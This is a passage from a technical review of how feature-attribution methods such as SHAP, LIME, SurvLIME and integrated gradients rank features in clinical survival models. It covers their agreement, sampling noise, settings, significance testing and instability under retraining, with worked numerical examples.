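The features in both ranking simulations were uncorrelated or, it appears, independent, which helps every method that changes features separately. If any combination of values can occur, SurvLIME's neighbours, SurvSHAP(t)'s mixtures of two patients' values and the points on GradSHAP(t)'s paths all look like plausible patients. With clinical data, many would be implausible. Because this helps all three methods, it doesn't obviously explain why SurvLIME did worse, but all three could do worse on hospital data than in these simulations.

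Independence also hides the question of what the correct order is. Suppose a network's log-risk score is

g(x) = 0.5 · (creatinine) + 0.4 · (urea) + 0.6 · (age),

with all features standardised. Creatinine and urea both reflect kidney function and have a correlation of 0.9, while age is independent of both. By coefficient, age ranks first. But creatinine on its own has a covariance of 0.86 with the score, urea 0.85 and age only 0.60, so by the information each feature carries alone, age ranks last. If the features were independent, the two orders would coincide, and a simulation could not reveal which one a method recovers.

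In *DynSurvX*, Nguyen and Guilloux (2026) simulated patients with three fixed features, with a correlation of 0.5 between neighbouring ones, and five measurements that changed over time, two of which directly affected the risk. They explained three survival models with their own SHAP-based method, DynSurvX, and compared it with the existing methods JointLIME and WindowSHAP. JointLIME, a LIME-related method for repeated measurements, missed several influential features. WindowSHAP found the main changing measurements but estimated their importance less accurately than DynSurvX.

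The comparison has limits. Nguyen and Guilloux say their theoretical importance scores are not directly equivalent to DynSurvX's attributions, and they ran WindowSHAP on only some of the feature combinations because of memory constraints. They also warn that DynSurvX can create unrealistic patients when features depend strongly on one another, and a correlation of 0.5 is too weak to test this well.

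Nguyen and Guilloux found that DynSurvX's ranking came closest to the theoretical one for CoxSig, the model that predicted best. For a version of DeepHit, it gave too much weight to recent measurements, and for the third model, DySurv, it spread importance too widely. They note that when a model predicts poorly, they can't tell whether a discrepancy comes from the model or from the explanation. Krzyziński and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by explaining a Cox model with known coefficients.

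### Removal tests on hospital records

In *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran removal tests on real hospital records from the MIMIC-IV database. They trained three networks to predict each of three outcomes: death, length of stay and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous complication of diabetes). These are classification tasks, not survival analysis, but the explanation methods are the same.

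They measured comprehensiveness, the drop in the predicted probability after removing the features that a method calls relevant, and sufficiency, the drop after removing those it calls irrelevant. A faithful explanation should have high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency, so they scored each method by

comprehensiveness × (1 − sufficiency).

They explained about 1,000 randomly chosen samples per task and compared the methods across the nine pairs of network and task.

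| Method | Pairs in which it beat random attributions | Pairs in which it beat LIME |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Integrated gradients | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| SHAP | 9 of 9 | 7 of 9 |
| LIME | 6 of 9 | – |

In three of the nine pairs, then, picking features at random was more faithful than LIME. Integrated gradients also beat SHAP in seven pairs.

LIME was at a disadvantage in this test because Fan and colleagues gave it only 200 neighbours per explanation, which is few for records with many measurements at many times. More neighbours would have reduced the noise, but computing time is a real constraint. Even at this setting, they estimate that explaining the predictions for all 137,778 patients in the mortality data would take 64 hours with LIME and 300 with SHAP. They also count wins without considering the margins, and a removal test can favour integrated gradients if it replaces features with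 values close to the reference values that method uses.

LIME sometimes scores higher than SHAP. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) measured faithfulness with a rank correlation that is near zero for random attributions, and averaged it over many models of similar accuracy. On house prices, LIME scored 0.71 and SHAP 0.63. On wine quality, LIME scored 0.31 and SHAP 0.29. Scores differed far more between datasets than between methods, so the explanation still has to be tested on the network in question, even if the method did well in a published benchmark.

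### What a correct SHAP value can't tell

Even an exactly computed attribution may not answer the reader's question. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved this in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) for methods that are both complete (another term for locally accurate) and linear, which include integrated gradients and SHAP. A method is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone.

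The theorem concerns a user who relies on attributions alone to answer questions about the model's behaviour near a patient, such as whether predicted risk rises or falls when blood pressure rises a little. Bilodeau and colleagues measure how often the user is right for the least favourable model of each kind, which in this example means one where risk rises and one where it falls. They prove that, if the class of possible models is rich enough, the user can't be sure of doing better than random guessing.

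For example, two networks with systolic blood pressure as their only input could both assign a log-risk of 0 at the reference value of 120 and 0.8 at the patient's value of 160.

| Blood pressure | 120 | 150 | 155 | 160 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Network A | 0 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Network B | 0 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.8 |

Integrated gradients and SHAP give blood pressure an attribution of +0.8 in both networks, because completeness requires it. Lowering the patient's pressure from 160 to 155 reduces the predicted risk in network A but increases it in network B. The attribution correctly measures the difference from the reference but gives no information about the slope at 160.

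The same holds for an attribution of zero. Integrated gradients always give a feature zero when the patient's value equals the reference value, however steeply the prediction depends on that feature. Shapley values close to zero don't, in general, show that a feature has no effect either, but Bilodeau and colleagues cite a clinical-trial study that used them to conclude that some eligibility criteria had no effect on the hazard ratio for survival.

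Integrated gradients and SHAP can still be useful, because the theorem is a worst-case result and doesn't apply to linear models. It also assumes that a feature can take more than a few values, so it has little bearing on 0/1 features such as liver metastases. The plain gradient, which isn't complete, gives the right direction for a very small change. For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing the feature and running the model again, as many times as the question requires. With a survival network, this takes a fraction of a second per patient.

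A feature that ranks high by mean absolute SHAP value accounts for much of the difference between patients and the reference, but a small change in it wouldn't necessarily matter.

### Measuring agreement between methods

When no correct explanation is known, many researchers run two explanation methods and check whether they agree. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly use such methods. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods for the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. Almost all said that attribution sizes from different methods are not comparable, so they compared the top features, their order and their signs.

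Krishna and colleagues turned these criteria into measures. For two explanations A and B, feature agreement is the share of the top k features that they have in common:

|top_k(A) ∩ top_k(B)| / k.

Rank agreement is stricter and counts only the shared features that hold the same position in both lists. Sign agreement counts the shared features that have the same sign in both. All three measures range from 0 to 1. Krishna and colleagues defined them for single predictions, but they work equally well for group rankings.

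These measures need to be compared with chance. If two methods ranked 14 features at random, they would share at least three of their top five about 20% of the time, but they would put at least three features in the same top-five positions only about 0.4% of the time.

### Two rankings for patients with bone metastases

*Explainable Deep Learning Model for Predicting Overall Survival*, a study of palliative radiotherapy, reports enough data to calculate these measures. It used records of 472 patients from one Japanese hospital, 242 of whom died within a year of starting treatment. The researchers trained DeepSurv on 14 features with five-fold cross-validation, repeated ten times, producing 50 networks. DeepSurv's C-index was 0.779, compared with 0.763 for a Cox model, and the confidence intervals overlapped widely.

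They ranked the features twice, by mean absolute SHAP value for predicted one-year risk and by median SurvLIME coefficient. They also fitted a Cox model to all 472 patients. Ranks are in brackets, and hazard ratios are per standard deviation of the feature.

| Feature | SHAP | SurvLIME | Cox hazard ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Poor performance status | 0.178 (1) | +0.472 (1) | 2.21 |
| Male sex | 0.067 (2) | not in top five | 1.15 |
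| High-risk primary tumour | 0.063 (3) | +0.138 (3) | 1.33 |
| Multiple bone metastases | 0.047 (4) | not in top five | 1.28 |
| Distant lymph node metastases | 0.035 (5) | +0.100 (5) | 1.22 |
| Planned dose | 0.033 (6) | −0.168 (2) | 0.71 |
| Liver metastases | 0.032 (7) | +0.116 (4) | 1.28 |

The two top-five lists share performance status, high-risk primary tumour and lymph node metastases, so feature agreement is 3 in 5. All three have the same rank in both lists, so rank agreement is also 3 in 5. Sign agreement is 3 in 5 too. The signs for SHAP come from the study's plot of individual patients, because a mean absolute value has no sign.

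The result is sensitive to small differences. The features SHAP ranks fifth, sixth and seventh are only 0.003 apart. If planned dose had ranked fifth instead of lymph node metastases, feature agreement would have stayed at 3 in 5, but rank agreement would have dropped to 2 in 5.

SHAP and SurvLIME disagree most about male sex, which SHAP ranks second but which is not among the five largest coefficients reported for SurvLIME. According to the study's discussion, both methods ranked male sex just after performance status, but planned dose came second in the study's SurvLIME results.

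The Cox model's feature ranking is closer to SurvLIME's than to SHAP's. Its top five features include four of SurvLIME's top five and three of SHAP's. The Cox ranking, by size of log hazard ratio, is performance status, planned dose, high-risk primary tumour, then liver and multiple bone metastases, which tie after rounding. Male sex is eighth, behind lung metastases, and the 95% confidence interval for its hazard ratio is 1.00 to 1.32. The five published SurvLIME coefficients are also nearly proportional to the Cox log hazard ratios, ranging from 0.47 to 0.60 times their size.

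This doesn't prove that SurvLIME was the more faithful method. Its surrogate is a Cox model, so its rankings will tend to resemble those of a Cox model. The Cox coefficients also aren't a correct answer for DeepSurv, which may have learned something different about sex. The Cox table also omits one of the network's features, the number of metastatic sites outside the bones, because it is an exact sum of other features. The network could have divided the effect of liver metastases between this count and the liver metastasis feature in many ways.

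The two rankings should differ somewhat because they measure different things. SurvLIME's median coefficient measures how strongly the prediction responds to a feature, whereas SHAP's mean absolute value also depends on how far patients' values for that feature are from the average. Two-thirds of the patients had the same planned dose, which lowers the dose's average contribution and may explain why SHAP ranks it only sixth.

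But this can't explain the position of male sex. For a 0/1 feature present in a share p of patients, the mean distance from the average is 2√(p(1 − p)) standard deviations, which gives 0.97 for male sex. Performance status, which has three levels, has a mean distance of 0.87. If DeepSurv had used the Cox coefficients, male sex would have had roughly a fifth of the SHAP importance of performance status, but the published figure is 38%.

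The networks may have learned an effect of sex that varies between patients, which a median would partly hide. Alternatively, the rankings may differ because they describe different networks. The SHAP ranking pools explanations from all 50 networks, while the SurvLIME ranking uses only the five from the first round of cross-validation, and retraining can change a ranking. The researchers could settle this by switching each patient's recorded sex, running the same networks again, and averaging the change in predicted risk.

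The study also argues that the agreement between SHAP and the Cox coefficients suggests simple, additive feature effects. That agreement is weak, since male sex ranks second in one list and eighth in the other. The similar accuracy of DeepSurv and the Cox model is better evidence for such effects.

### Why agreement doesn't validate a ranking

Li (2026), in *Heart failure risk prediction based on machine learning and interpretability analysis*, argues that agreement between explanation methods validates their rankings. Li compared ten algorithms on a public dataset of 2,169 patients with 15 features and explained the best one with SHAP and LIME. For the LIME ranking, Li averaged the absolute weights over 50 randomly chosen test patients. Both methods ranked ejection fraction (the share of blood that the heart's main chamber pumps out with each beat) first, diabetes second and age third. Li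 concludes that these are "indisputable core predictive factors" regardless of method.

The match is not a coincidence, since two random rankings of 15 features would have the same top three in the same order only once in 2,730 tries. But the best algorithm was logistic regression, a linear model on the log-odds scale. Li's SHAP values are the model's coefficients multiplied by how far each patient's feature values are from the average, and LIME estimates the same coefficients from the model's predictions, so both methods recovered numbers that Li could have read directly from the model. Their agreement is a useful check on the software, but not evidence that they would agree on a neural network.

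The agreement also depends on comparing only the top three features. SHAP ranks hypertension fourth and creatinine fifth, while LIME ranks anaemia fourth and hypertension fifth. For the top five, feature agreement is 4 in 5, and rank agreement is 3 in 5, which matches the rank agreement in the bone-metastasis study.

A more serious problem is the outcome variable, a high- or low-risk label assigned to each patient by an undocumented method. Li acknowledges "outcome circularity" and describes the model as reproducing guideline-based scoring. If the labels were calculated from ejection fraction, diabetes and age, then both explanations have recovered that formula. Applying more explanation methods to such data could not show whether these features predict heart failure.

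Methods can also agree because they share a flaw. The invented lung network adds a patient's weight in kilograms and subtracts the same weight in pounds. If both weights had a coefficient of 1.0 instead of 0.5, LIME, plain gradients and SHAP with separately replaced features would agree perfectly, ranking both weights above home oxygen, even though weight never changes the prediction for a real patient. All three methods change one weight while holding the other fixed, so a third method would add no evidence to the first two.

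Conversely, two methods can disagree without either being wrong. For the patient in the three-feature example, the plain gradient and integrated gradients rank the features in opposite orders, and both are exact. A doctor needs integrated gradients to learn why this patient's predicted survival is so far below average, and the gradient to learn how the prediction would change if a measurement were slightly different.

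Few practitioners in the studies by Krishna and colleagues resolved disagreements this way. In 86% of responses to a survey of 24 data scientists, the respondent either relied on an arbitrary rule, such as using a favourite method, or did not know what to do.

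## How rankings change with random sampling and settings

Two runs of the same explanation method can also rank features differently. LIME draws new random neighbours every time it explains a patient's prediction, so its attributions change even if the network, the patient and the settings stay the same. SmoothGrad and GradSHAP(t) also sample randomly. The plain gradient and integrated gradients with a fixed reference patient involve no random sampling. Rerunning them never changes a ranking, but changing their settings can.

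### How much LIME changes between runs

In *S-LIME*, Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021) trained a random forest to distinguish benign from malignant breast tumours using 30 features. They ran LIME 100 times on one test case, with 1,000 neighbours per run, and used the lasso to select five features each time. Only three features appeared in all 100 explanations, and their order varied.

Pachón-García and colleagues ran SurvLIME 100 times for each of 200 simulated patients, 100 from each of two datasets, with 1,000 neighbours per run. They were explaining Cox models with five features, so they could compare SurvLIME's coefficients with the true ones. The coefficients from typical runs were close to the true values, but those from each patient's worst run were much more scattered, especially in the dataset whose features were not centred on zero.

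This was an easy test because a Cox surrogate can in principle match a Cox model exactly, whichever neighbours are sampled, and sampling noise arises only where the surrogate can't match the model. The scatter probably came from SurvLIME's missing intercept and from its weight, which grows without limit near H = 1. A network with thresholds and interactions would add more noise.

Noisy attributions don't always produce a noisy ranking. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, explained a random forest's income predictions for 120 people. LIME, with 5,000 neighbours, was 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent between runs than SHAP. Patel also grouped age into 3, 5 or 10 bins in two ways, giving six versions of the feature to pass to the forest. Binning changed LIME's attribution for age more than rerunning LIME did in only two of the six versions. The rankings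 hardly changed, with a median rank correlation above 0.979, and rerunning LIME changed them more than binning did. Without the reruns for comparison, Patel could have mistaken noise for an effect of binning.

### Measuring stability

Visani, Bagli and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical stability indices for LIME*, proposed two measures. The Variables Stability Index (VSI) compares the features that different runs select:

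VSI = 100 × average over pairs of runs of |F_a ∩ F_b| / k,

where F_a is the set of k features that run a keeps. If three runs keep {age, stage, sodium}, {age, stage, urea} and {age, stage, sodium}, the pairs share 2/3, 2/3 and 3/3 of their features, so the VSI is 78.

The Coefficients Stability Index (CSI) compares coefficient sizes across runs. For each feature, it takes the coefficient's 95% confidence interval from every run that kept the feature and finds the share of interval pairs that overlap. The CSI is the average share across features, again multiplied by 100. Visani and colleagues computed both indices from ten runs on a credit-risk model in about 11 seconds. They warn that high values show only that the runs agree, since LIME can repeat an explanation that doesn't match the model.

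Neither the VSI nor the CSI shows whether a SurvLIME ranking is stable. SurvLIME keeps every feature, so its VSI is always 100. The CSI can be high even if the order changes in every run, because noisier coefficients have wider confidence intervals. If the intervals are correct, two of them overlap about 99.4% of the time, however large the noise is.

A rank correlation measures the stability of the order directly. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) averages Spearman's correlation ρ over all pairs of R runs:

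2/(R(R − 1)) · Σ ρ(run a, run b), over all pairs with a < b.

To rank features by the size of their scores, the analyst should first take the scores' absolute values. *Inpainting Insights* (2026) measures agreement between rankings with Kendall's W, which ranges from 0 for no agreement to 1 for complete agreement. W averaged 0.889 across 100 images, with ten LIME runs on each.

### Four ways to reduce the noise

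S-LIME adds neighbours until the selection is repeatable. The lasso builds an explanation by adding, at each step, the feature most correlated with whatever the surrogate hasn't yet explained. Let ĉ₁ and ĉ₂ be the scores of the two best candidates, n the number of neighbours, and V the variance of the difference for a single neighbour. S-LIME accepts the leader only if

ĉ₁ − ĉ₂ > Z · √(2V/n),

where Z is 1.64 for a 5% error rate. The 2 is there because a repeat run would have noise of its own. If the gap is half as large as it needs to be, S-LIME starts again with four times as many neighbours. If it is a tenth as large, S-LIME needs 100 times as many. Two equally important features would keep it running forever, so the user sets a maximum.

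Zhou and colleagues tested whether rankings stay the same between runs, using a recurrent network that predicts sepsis from 600 inputs (25 features over 24 hours). They measured the overlap between two runs' top five inputs as the number in both lists divided by the number in either list. For two patients, the overlap averaged 0.26 and 0.18 with LIME, which used 1,000 neighbours, and 1.0 and 0.78 with S-LIME, which used up to 100,000.

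OptiLIME (Visani, Bagli and Chesani, 2020) changes the kernel width instead. In the paper's experiments, a wider kernel made LIME more stable but made the surrogate fit the model less well. OptiLIME therefore searches for the widest kernel that still reaches a chosen fit, such as an R² of 0.9. On a tree-based survival model of 14,407 Americans, it took 123 seconds for one person and 147 for another. At that speed, 100 test patients would take almost four hours. Each patient also gets a different kernel width, so a group ranking would combine attributions that describe neighbourhoods of different sizes.

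In *GLIME*, Tan, Tian and Li (2023) found that LIME's default settings for images give almost all neighbours a closeness weight near zero, so a few neighbours determine the result. GLIME removes these weights. It draws neighbours from a distribution that already favours close ones, then counts them equally. On 100 images, LIME's top 20 regions had an overlap of only about 0.4 between runs, even with over 2,000 neighbours, whereas GLIME was stable with 200 to 400. GLIME takes no extra computing time, but the user still has to choose how wide to make the neighbourhood.

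*Green LIME* (Stadler, Müller and Harman, 2025) uses the theory of experimental design to choose neighbours, based on which inputs allow the surrogate's coefficients to be estimated most precisely. With one feature, these inputs are two points on either side of the patient, and the method scatters its neighbours closely around them. In a one-feature example with ten neighbours per run, the surrogate's average error was lower than LIME's at 10 of 11 points. The method first needs a well-chosen kernel width, which Stadler and colleagues took from OptiLIME's slow search. It is most useful when each prediction takes a lot of computation, which is rarely true of a small survival network.

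All four methods stabilise explanations of a single number, which for a survival network could be the log-risk score or the risk at one time horizon.

### SurvLIMEpy's default neighbourhood

SurvLIMEpy's default kernel width b, measured in standard deviations of each feature, depends only on the numbers of training patients and features. The radiotherapy study, *Explainable Deep Learning Model for Predicting Overall Survival*, had 14 features and about 378 training patients in each round of cross-validation, so the default would be

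b = [4 / (378 × 16)]^(1/18) ≈ 0.67.

This neighbourhood is hardly local, because all 14 features change at once and a typical neighbour is therefore 0.67 × √14, or about 2.5, standard deviations from the patient. More data would barely narrow it. Because of the exponent 1/18, halving the width would take 2¹⁸ times as many patients, or about 99 million in total. The formula comes from a rule for estimating how densely patients are spread, and it doesn't measure how far from a patient the network stays close to linear.

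SurvLIMEpy also loses many of its neighbours, because it weights them by the same normal density from which it draws them. The effective number of neighbours is

(Σ w)² / Σ w²,

which equals the actual number if all the weights w are the same. For one feature, with the largest possible weight set to 1, the average weight is 1/√2 and the average squared weight is 1/√3. The effective share is therefore (1/2)/(1/√3), or 0.866. The features are independent, so with p features the share is 0.866^p, whatever the kernel width. Of 1,000 neighbours, that leaves about 133 with 14 features and 13 with 30.

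LIME's default width, which Stadler and colleagues give as 0.75 · √p, has the opposite problem. The next table assumes 378 training patients and 1,000 neighbours drawn around the patient. Its widths are standard deviations after weighting.

| Features | SurvLIMEpy: width | SurvLIMEpy: effective neighbours | LIME: width | LIME: effective neighbours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 0.34 | 487 | 0.86 | 837 |
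| 14 | 0.47 | 133 | 0.94 | 914 |
| 30 | 0.56 | 13 | 0.97 | 954 |

LIME uses nearly all its neighbours because its neighbourhood is almost as wide as the whole patient group. GLIME's approach would let SurvLIMEpy use all 1,000 neighbours while keeping its narrower neighbourhood. It draws neighbours with a standard deviation of b/√2 and weights them equally, which targets the same explanation.

The loss matters most for a single run on a single patient, with many features and a strongly nonlinear network. The random error is about 1.5 to 2.2 times as large as with 1,000 equally weighted neighbours when there are 14 features, and about 5 to 7 times as large when there are 30, depending on how the network departs from linearity. The loss hardly matters if the log-risk score is close to linear near the patient, because then even 133 neighbours determine the coefficients almost exactly. Averaging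 several runs also helps. SurvLIMEpy has a function that does this, with ten runs by default, which raises the effective number of neighbours with 14 features to about 1,330.

### Kernel width as a choice

No number of neighbours can settle how wide the neighbourhood should be. Suppose a network has learned

g(x) = 0.15 · (age) + Φ((creatinine − 1)/0.2),

with both features standardised. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so the second term is a smooth step. It adds almost nothing at average creatinine and almost 1 once creatinine is well over one standard deviation above average. The patient has average creatinine. With unlimited neighbours and an intercept, LIME gives these coefficients for the log-risk score:

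| Width after weighting | Age | Creatinine | First |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| close to 0 (the plain gradient) | 0.15 | 0.00 | age |
| 0.47 (SurvLIMEpy's default, 14 features) | 0.15 | 0.12 | age |
| 0.94 (LIME's default, 14 features) | 0.15 | 0.24 | creatinine |

The narrow neighbourhood shows that a small rise in creatinine would hardly change this patient's prediction, while the wide one reaches the step and shows that a large rise would change it. *Regional Explanations* (2026) notes that choosing the width is particularly difficult when there are many features.

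### Reference patient and integration steps

Integrated gradients and SHAP explain how a patient's prediction differs from a reference prediction, so changing the reference can reverse the feature ranking. Suppose the log-risk score rises by 0.03 per year of age and by 0.2 for each 1 g/dL fall in haemoglobin. In the patient group, age and haemoglobin are normally distributed, with means of 65 years and 13 g/dL and standard deviations of 10 years and 2 g/dL. One patient is 70 years old and has a haemoglobin of 10 g/dL.

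| Reference patient | This patient: age | This patient: haemoglobin | Group mean absolute: age | Group mean absolute: haemoglobin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average (65 years, 13 g/dL) | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| Healthy adult (40 years, 14 g/dL) | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.36 |

Haemoglobin ranks first with the average reference and age ranks first with the healthy reference, both for this patient and for the group. The score is linear, so neither ranking has approximation error. The ranking with the average reference shows what distinguishes patients from the group average, while the ranking with the healthy reference mostly shows that they are older than 40.

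The number of integration steps differs from the other settings because integrated gradients have one correct value, and any deviation from it is numerical error. For the earlier patient with an S-shaped effect of a blood marker, at the horizon where H₀ = 0.2, the exact integrated gradients are −26.8 percentage points for the marker and −25.0 for tumour size. If the software averages the slopes at ten equally spaced points, the last of them at the patient, it gets −25.3 and −25.6, which puts tumour size first. The three attributions still add up to within about 1% of the right total, so checking the sum would hardly reveal the mistake. Using the midpoints of ten equal intervals gives −26.8 and −25.1, which puts the marker first.

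### Output and horizon

Explaining the risk of an event by a given time, instead of the probability of surviving past that time, reverses the sign of every feature's score but leaves the ranking by size unchanged. Other changes to the output or time horizon can reorder the features. In the earlier example with a low-risk and a high-risk group, the tumour marker ranked first at 5 months and age ranked first at 50 months.

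LIME's sampling noise also depends on which model output it explains. If a DeepSurv network has a linear log-risk score, LIME recovers the score's coefficients without noise. The survival probability, however, is a curved function of that score. For a patient with a 90.5% probability of surviving to the horizon, raising the score by 0.5 lowers that probability by 5.7 points, while lowering the score by 0.5 raises it by 3.6 points. No straight line fits both changes, so LIME's coefficients depend on which neighbours it samples.

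### What averaging over patients cancels

Averaging LIME's signed attributions over patients reduces their random errors if those errors are independent between patients. For example, a random error of 0.1 per patient falls to 0.01 in the mean over 100 patients. Averaging does not reduce an error that all the explanations share, which can come from a missing intercept, an unsuitable kernel width or a poor integration rule.

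An analyst can also accidentally give every patient the same random error. GradSHAP(t) compares each patient with ten reference patients by default, and the average of a sample that small is typically off by 1/√10, or about 0.32, standard deviations. If the same ten are used for everyone, this error shifts all the attributions for a feature in the same direction. For a linear score and normally distributed features, a shift of this size raises the mean absolute attribution by only about 5%, but it can entirely determine the signed mean. Similarly, resetting the random seed before each patient gives every patient the same pattern of LIME neighbours, which makes the result reproducible but may stop the errors from cancelling across patients.

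Taking absolute values turns noise into bias, because positive and negative errors then add up instead of cancelling. This is especially serious when the analyst ranks features by coefficient times value, as SurvLIME users do with unstandardised data. Suppose serum sodium averages 140 mmol/L with a standard deviation of 4, and age averages 70 years with a standard deviation of 10, so their averages are 35 and 7 standard deviations above zero. Suppose also that sodium has no effect, age has a coefficient of 0.3 per standard deviation, and both coefficients have a random error of 0.1. For an average patient, an error of 0.1 gives sodium an absolute score of 3.5, which is higher than age's true score of 2.1.

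| | Age | Sodium |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True product | 2.1 | 0 |
| Mean absolute product, one run per patient | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| Mean absolute product, ten runs averaged first | 2.1 | 0.9 |

With one run per patient, sodium ranks first even with a million patients. Averaging each patient's runs before taking absolute values fixes this. Standardising the features also helps, since it removes the large multipliers.

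### Testing whether two ranks differ

Goldwasser and Hooker (2024), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, test whether an observed order could be due to sampling noise. If the closest competitor is the runner-up, their test accepts the top feature when

(φ̂₁ − φ̂₂) / √(s₁²/R + s₂²/R) > 1.96,

where φ̂₁ and φ̂₂ are the two features' average scores over R runs, and s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of their scores between runs. This controls the error rate at 5%. An ordinary one-sided test would use 1.64, but here the same data also picked the leader. The leader has to pass against every lower-ranked feature, so a feature in fourth place with very noisy scores can prevent acceptance. If the leader passes, the analyst tests the second feature against those below it, and continues until a test fails. The chance of any error among the accepted ranks stays at 5%.

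For a group ranking, the analyst keeps the patients fixed and reruns LIME on all of them with new random numbers. Suppose ten such reruns give urea an average score of 0.30 and tumour stage 0.25, with standard deviations of 0.06 and 0.08. The statistic is 0.05/0.032, or 1.6, so the order is unproven. The number of runs needed is about

(1.96/0.05)² · (0.06² + 0.08²) ≈ 15.4,

or 16 in practice. With so few runs, a threshold from the t-distribution (2.26 for ten) is safer, because the standard deviations are themselves uncertain. The formula also assumes that the two scores have independent errors. LIME computes all its coefficients from the same neighbours, so it is better to record the gap between the two scores in each rerun and test whether its average differs from zero.

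The analyst can't keep adding runs until the test succeeds, because each repeat of the test is another chance of a false positive. Goldwasser and Hooker either discard the old runs and draw a new, larger set, or use a stricter test that allows for repeated testing.

The basic test was applied to SHAP explanations of neural networks on five datasets. On a credit dataset with 20 features, it could not confirm even the top feature for more than a quarter of the inputs. For LIME, combining S-LIME with a stricter threshold could not confirm a complete top five on two of the five datasets.

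A statistically significant gap can still be too small to matter, since enough runs will separate scores of 0.300 and 0.299. The test also applies only to the settings used, so in the creatinine example, enough runs would confirm age as the top feature at one kernel width and creatinine at the other.

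## How rankings change with retraining and correlated features

Retraining a network can change its feature ranking even if the explanation method makes no errors. Training optimizes for accurate predictions, and networks that rely on different features can be almost equally accurate.

### Two nearly identical blood tests

Haemoglobin is the concentration of the oxygen-carrying protein in blood, and haematocrit is the share of blood volume that red cells take up. Both fall in anaemia. Suppose their correlation is 0.98, and four networks have learned linear log-risk scores with the coefficients below. All features are standardised, and age is independent of both blood tests.

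| Network | Haemoglobin | Haematocrit | Age | Order by size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | −0.5 | −0.1 | 0.4 | haemoglobin, age, haematocrit |
| B | −0.1 | −0.5 | 0.4 | haematocrit, age, haemoglobin |
| C | −0.3 | −0.3 | 0.4 | age, then the blood tests tied |
| D | −0.9 | +0.3 | 0.4 | haemoglobin, age, haematocrit |

For the same patient, the scores from A and B typically differ by 0.08, or about 8% in hazard, yet the two networks rank the blood tests in opposite orders. Age has the same coefficient in A, B and C but ranks first only in C, because C splits the effect of anaemia evenly between the two tests.

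The data say little about which network is right. In a Cox model with modest effects, the standard error of the difference between the two coefficients is about

√(2 / (m(1 − ρ))),

where m is the number of deaths and ρ the correlation. For their sum, 1 + ρ replaces 1 − ρ. With 200 deaths, the standard error is 0.07 for the sum and 0.71 for the difference. Estimating the difference as precisely as the sum would take about 19,800 deaths.

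Training also adds randomness. For a linear score, plain gradient descent corrects an error in the sum of the two weights about 99 times faster than an error in their difference, so the difference can stay close to its random starting value if training stops early. A penalty on large weights pulls the network towards the even split in C, but a weak penalty may not pull it far before training ends.

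### Sets of equally accurate models

The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after a film whose witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. As *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) recounts, Breiman's concern was that if many models fit the data well, it is unclear which one to interpret. *Rashomon perspective for measuring uncertainty in the survival predictive maintenance models* (2025), which deals with machine failures, defines the set of good survival models as every model f with

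L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε.

L is a measure of error such as the Brier score, f* is the best model, and ε is the extra error the analyst will accept. In the METABRIC comparison by Kvamme and colleagues, an ε of 0.005 on the Brier score would include CoxTime and DeepSurv in the set and exclude the linear Cox model.

Near-duplicate pairs are the simplest case, but a network can also replace one feature with a combination of several others. In the bone-metastasis data, for example, the count of metastatic sites is an exact sum of other inputs. Retraining can affect predictions as well as explanations. In *Instability in clinical risk stratification models using deep learning*, Lopez-Martinez, Yakubovich and colleagues (2022) trained the same networks repeatedly on the same health records. Overall accuracy stayed stable, but results for individual patients could differ significantly.

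### Seed, sample and architecture

The random seed sets a network's starting weights and the order in which patient records are used in training. Retraining with only the seed changed shows how much the feature ranking depends on this randomness. Changing the training sample shows how much the ranking depends on which patients the hospital happened to enrol, and changing the architecture shows how much it depends on the researcher's design decisions.

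Many retraining experiments change several things at once. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) trained 50 boosted-tree models to classify breast tumours from 30 features, which form 435 pairs. They called a pair unstable if more than 10% of the models ranked it in the less common order. They found 162 unstable pairs when the split into training and test patients also changed between runs, and 102 when it stayed fixed.

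Fixing the seed doesn't keep rankings stable when the training data changes. Without random subsampling, the boosted trees gave identical rankings for every seed, but when Caraker and colleagues fixed the seed and trained on different 80% samples of the data, 45 pairs were unstable. *Consistency of feature attribution in deep learning architectures for multi-omics* examines the effects of architecture and of random parts of training, such as starting weights, in networks that combine several kinds of molecular data.

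### How much the top of a ranking changes

In *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification*, Balfaqih and Arief (2026) predicted whether each of 5,964 shipments of medical supplies went by air or by surface. They trained each model with 20 seeds and ranked its 47 features by mean absolute SHAP value over 100 test shipments. They then compared the top-five lists from each pair of runs by Jaccard similarity (the number of shared features divided by the number of distinct features across both lists).

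| Model | Average top-five overlap | Standard deviation across pairs of runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 0.80 | 0.17 |
| Random forest | 0.76 | 0.13 |
| Baseline neural network | 0.38 | 0.19 |

Two top-five lists score 0.25 if they share two features and 0.43 if they share three, so two runs of the neural network typically agreed on two or three of the top five. The 0.38 score probably overstates how much the rankings of a well-trained network would change. The baseline appears to be the smallest network, with two hidden units, which was the least accurate and varied most in accuracy between runs. Each seed also redrew the training sample, so the score reflects changes in the data as well as the randomness of training.

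A rank correlation over all 47 features would have given a different picture. By that measure, the most stable model was logistic regression, with an average Spearman correlation of 0.917, while the tree ensembles scored only 0.76 to 0.79. Spearman's correlation is

1 − 6 Σ dⱼ² / (n(n² − 1)),

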